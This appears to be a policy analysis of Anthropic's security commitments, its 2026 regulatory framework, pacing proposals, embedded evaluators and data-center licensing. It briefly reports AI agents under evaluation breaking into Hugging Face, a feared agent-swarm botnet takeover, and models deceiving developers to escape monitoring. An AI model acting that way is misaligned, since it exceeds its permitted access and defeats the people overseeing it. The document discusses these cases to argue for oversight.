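Anthropic sets out its voluntary safety commitments in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In the version in force since July 2026, the company promises to maintain or improve its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which combine safeguards against misuse with security for model weights. Anthropic first activated these protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

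Anthropic had described many of the security measures in 2024, when some were still plans. It wanted any access to model weights to be temporary and to require approval from several people. It also planned to sweep for listening devices and to set up decoys, including fake model weights, to expose intruders.

Under the 2025 policy, as Habryka quotes it, ASL-3 was meant to protect against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and government programs that attack many targets indiscriminately, but not against government programs that specifically target Anthropic. The company's commitment thus left out a rival state that wants a frontier model, the most obvious suspect in the theft Anthropic had described to OSTP.

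Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 standard further in May 2025. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the policy's changelog records that Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a foreign state. Anthropic reasoned that the danger of chemical or biological weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. These people were more likely to get around a model's safeguards than to steal its weights, which few employees could do anyway. That argument is reasonable for terrorists, but it does not address a foreign intelligence service, which needs to recruit only one employee.

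The change led to a public dispute about the companies that host Anthropic's models. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), Oliver Habryka argued that Anthropic had promised in its policy to protect against corporate spies, including those at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. If an executive at one of these companies approved a theft, its staff would have physical access to machines holding the model weights. Habryka put the chance that any of the three would attempt such a theft within a year at only about 6 percent, but he objected because Anthropic had promised to withstand one.

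Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections applied in every cloud environment. Holden Karnofsky, who later led a rewrite of the policy, said that the threat Habryka described was out of scope because the May 2025 change excluded sophisticated insiders. The policy defined these as insiders with access to "systems that process model weights". Habryka answered that few readers would count another company's staff as insiders, and that counting them would expand the group from perhaps 50–100 people to 2,000 or 3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights. But Habryka had the better argument about the policy's text, and Karnofsky admitted that he did not know why it referred to systems instead of the weights themselves and said he would push for clearer wording.

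Anthropic made a larger retreat when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It dropped the 2025 version's description of the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safety and security measures. It also reduced Security Level 4, a standard from the research organization RAND, from part of its plans for more capable models to a recommendation for the whole industry. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this level as protection against theft by state-level adversaries.

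Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accused Anthropic of breaking promises on which people had based important decisions. In its defense, Anthropic argues that one careful company cannot keep the overall risk low if its competitors carry on without similar protections. The argument is somewhat persuasive for theft, because a spy who cannot reach Claude's weights can try a less secure company. Williams and Freund accept much of this reasoning. They note that Anthropic did not lower any existing protections and that the old policy had an escape clause in case competitors did less. But they argue that, by its own logic, Anthropic should have campaigned harder for regulation.

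The June framework partly answered that criticism. Anthropic also says that outside governance of all leading developers is probably the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry. But its security proposals to the government do not include Security Level 4 or an equivalent. A law based on them would bind Anthropic's competitors but might not require the protection that Anthropic says it cannot promise alone.

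Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out the company's current plans as public but nonbinding goals. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that networks isolated from the internet would be practical within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes of isolated research environments, though it had given less attention to their physical security. It planned to run some models in isolation soon. It had also built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from the expected weights, which could reveal tampering. As its own data center construction grew, it added goals for the physical security of those sites.

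Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Its recommendations for the industry call for roughly Security Level 4 once systems can do this. Anthropic aims to broadly strengthen its own security by July 1, 2027, a few months after the earliest date it considers plausible.

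## Government visibility into training runs, compared with licensing data centers

A well-guarded model can still be dangerous, and government officials may not know it exists. In 2025 Anthropic mostly asked for rules that would keep the government informed. Since June 2026 it has also wanted the government to be able to stop a release, and in November Amodei extended this position to training.

### From voluntary testing to transparency laws

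In March 2025 Anthropic asked OSTP for better-equipped government evaluators to test models that companies volunteered. That July it proposed requiring large developers to disclose how they manage risk. It later supported SB 53, a California disclosure law, and similar laws in New York and Illinois.

Amodei explains this choice in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so an early law might have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real risks. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and warned that requirements of little value could take up 95 percent of a company's compliance effort. Disclosure would produce the evidence for more precise laws later.

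By June 2026, Amodei thought AI's risks were clear enough to justify binding rules like those for aircraft, with compulsory tests and government power to block or reverse a release. He said AI might soon be more comparable to weaponizable nuclear material than to an airliner, which would call for tougher measures. He did not specify those measures, but the United States licenses sites that handle nuclear material, so the comparison naturally suggests a facility license for AI.

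### The Advanced AI Framework

The Anthropic framework of June 2026 turns the aviation comparison into specific duties. It would apply to developers of models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, if they also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year.

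The duties concern four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make any of the other three worse.

| Duty | When | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework explaining how the developer evaluates risks and makes decisions | Continuous, with a yearly certificate of compliance | The public; the certificate goes to the agency |
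| Risk report covering all four risks | At least every six months | The public, with redactions |
| System card describing a model's tests and abilities | At general release of a model that is materially more capable or less protected than earlier ones | The public, with redactions |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | The agency, other federal bodies and national laboratories |
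| Independent evaluation | Regularly, starting within six months of the law's enactment | The public, through the evaluator's own review |

The outside evaluator would read the unredacted reports, use the developer's most capable models and question its staff. The evaluator could not have a financial interest in the developer, and would have to state in its published review whether it disagreed with the developer's main conclusions.

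Starting a training run would not trigger any of these duties, so a developer would not have to announce the run. Officials might first read about a new model in a risk report months after the company had started using it.

A cluster of 10,000 H100s could finish six training runs of 10^25 FLOP between one risk report and the next. At 40 percent of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second, so 10,000 of them perform 4×10^18. If they train one model without interruption, they reach 10^25 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The same run would take 1,700 chips about 170 days.

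Anthropic is less definite about how to block a model, and offers lawmakers several options. Under one option, the agency could act if a developer had not completed its reports or evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified or biased, or if the evaluator had too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then fine the developer or bar it from deploying further covered models until it corrected the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use.

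Anthropic also lists ways to limit the agency's discretion. Lawmakers could make the agency go to court for every remedy, with temporary orders available when a catastrophe is imminent. They could also bar it from acting on its own assessment of risk, require it to treat equally capable models alike, and give developers a fast route to judicial review.

This is weaker than the aviation model, in which an airliner needs a certificate before it can carry passengers. Under the framework, a developer could release a model without waiting for the agency's approval. If lawmakers adopted the limit on the agency's own judgment, officials who thought a model was dangerous could do nothing as long as the paperwork was complete and neither the developer nor a qualified evaluator had found a significant risk.

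### Oversight before release

Blocking a release comes too late if a model does harm while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave the break-in as one of two reasons for slowing down. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors.

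Under the June framework, OpenAI might not have had to report the break-in. Loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

Under Amodei's September plan, evaluators from organizations such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would work inside each company with nearly the same access as its employees. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the training process and the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. He would also rely on them to verify any agreement to slow down, since a company could otherwise break it by training in secret.

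Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei says this would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Democratic governments would also seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. He hopes to gain a year or two, without halting training, for research on making models safe before they reach critical levels of capability.

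*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes a July statement in which many people in the industry asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary.

Amodei's November principles cover training runs much more extensively than the framework does. Stanton reports that companies would assess the risks every time they began training a frontier model or started using one internally, and would share sensitive findings with evaluators or regulators. The government could block training as well as release. A "speed limit" would keep AI from improving itself without human involvement, for instance by requiring a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

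Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this waiting period as an experiment. Amodei also called Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in training its next model "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

The last principle, a limit on how fast the whole industry advances, would be the hardest to enforce. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability. Regulators would need to measure that level before training finished, and capability is much harder to measure than FLOP.

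In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stronger laws and that obeying a federal law should not protect a developer from lawsuits. But he considers the safety standard that Anthropic holds up to its competitors "still woefully inadequate" and doubts that it justifies Anthropic's part in the race.

### What a facility license would change

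Anthropic has backed the Diffusion Rule's authorization for companies building data centers abroad, which is the closest it has come to supporting a facility license. The June framework mentions licensing only for evaluators.

Congress could apply the same idea to US data centers above a certain size, making permits conditional on meeting security standards, allowing inspections and reporting large training runs.

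| | Advanced AI Framework | Domestic facility license |
|---|---|---|
| What the government controls | Deployment of a model | Operation of a data center |
| Who has the duties | Large developers | Data center operators |
| When it can act | Mostly at or after release | Before the site opens and at any time afterwards |
| Who checks | Independent evaluators, then an agency | The licensing agency's inspectors |
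| Remedy | Fines, a ban on further deployments, limits on models in use | Conditions on the permit, suspension or closure |

A cloud company that trains no models would have no duties under the framework, however many chips it owned, but a data center license would bind it directly. Licensing could be useful because the company knows who rents its chips and for how long. It could report a very large job even if the customer did not, though it would not know whether the resulting model was dangerous.

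The framework works better than data center licensing when a developer splits a training run between sites. If three data centers each contribute 4×10^24 FLOP, the total is 1.2×10^25 FLOP, which passes the threshold wherever the chips are. Under licensing, each operator would see less than half the threshold and might have nothing to report. The licensing agency could detect the run only by combining the three operators' records or requiring customers to declare the total.

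A powerful model that its developer uses only internally is a difficult case for both approaches. The framework would require the developer to describe the model in a risk report if it was substantially riskier than the models the developer sold. Anthropic sometimes counts internal use as deployment, so the agency could argue that its power to restrict deployed models applied, but the text is unclear on this point. A licensing agency that knew about the model could close the data center immediately, but this would also cut off everyone else who used the site. Amodei's November proposal addresses this case most directly because it explicitly covers internal use.

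A small company can exceed the FLOP threshold and still be exempt from the framework. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip per hour, 10,000 H100s would cost about $17 million for 29 days, less than 2 percent of the $1 billion in annual spending that would bring the company under the rules. If it also earned less than $500 million from AI, it would have no obligations to the agency. A facility license would at least require the data center operator to report the run.

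But the license would have to cover fairly small sites to catch that company. 10,000 H100s draw about 14 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. A license that started at 50 megawatts, the threshold in the Barragán bill, would miss them. A much lower threshold would cover many data centers that never train a frontier model.

The framework is therefore better for judging a known model, but licensing data centers would do more to reveal training runs the government doesn't know about. Congress could get much of that visibility by requiring operators to report large training runs, without giving officials the power to close a site.

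### Large companies and their evaluators

Critics accuse Anthropic of proposing rules that would shut out its competitors. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that generic drugs never reach the market. Amodei has answered that Anthropic tries very hard to make proposals that slow frontier companies down, according to Fortune (2026).

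The exemption for small companies supports him. The criticism is stronger in the case of large companies that publish their weights. Nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are published, so an evaluator would have good reason to judge it more harshly than a model like Claude, which Anthropic can withdraw.

A more practical problem is the shortage of evaluators. Anthropic concedes that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist", but would require developers to hire an evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. In a commentary on a similar plan from OpenAI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the plan "reads as a list of obligations but is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". Anthropic does name some prerequisites, including public funding, standards and perhaps licenses for evaluators, but six months is very little time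 to put them in place. If they were not ready, the agency would have to accept weak evaluations or punish developers for a shortage they had not caused.

Developers would also choose their own evaluators, at least at first. Karpf asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and a company that can pick a lenient evaluator is still partly policing itself. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases. Requiring random assignment from the start would better address the objection.

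### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Two days after Anthropic proposed a legal process for blocking models, the government restricted two of the company's models without such a process. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

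Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had described only a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and repair its flaws. Anthropic said other public models could do the same, and that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior administration official instead blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in addressing the vulnerabilities and said it had damaged the government's trust.

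The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. This law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a license for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had regularly used this power against particular Chinese chip buyers, but never so broadly.

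The restriction lasted 18 days. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government first let selected organizations use Mythos 5 again. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on June 30 that exports of the models no longer needed a license. General access to Fable returned the next day.

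Some observers suspected that the administration was targeting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk in February. Sobhan (2026) notes in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. That weakens the suspicion but doesn't remove it, because Anthropic received an order rather than a request.

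The episode supports Anthropic's case for safeguards. Under the strictest version of its framework, the agency would have had to identify a specific violation and persuade a court. But a new law would leave the Commerce Department's older powers in place unless Congress also limited them, and officials could use those powers to bypass the new process whenever it was inconvenient. A facility license would give them another way to bypass it, since they could shut down a developer's computing without making any finding about its models.

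It also weakens the argument that Congress should withhold a power to block models because officials might abuse it, since officials already have such a power. Just Security warns that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no option but to issue more private, one-off orders.

### The White House accord

In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded outside evaluators, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry.

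Advocacy does not require a company to let the evaluators in. According to Stanton, Amodei argued in the same essay that only a legal requirement would make every company comply, and that one noncompliant company could put the public at risk even if all the others operated safely.
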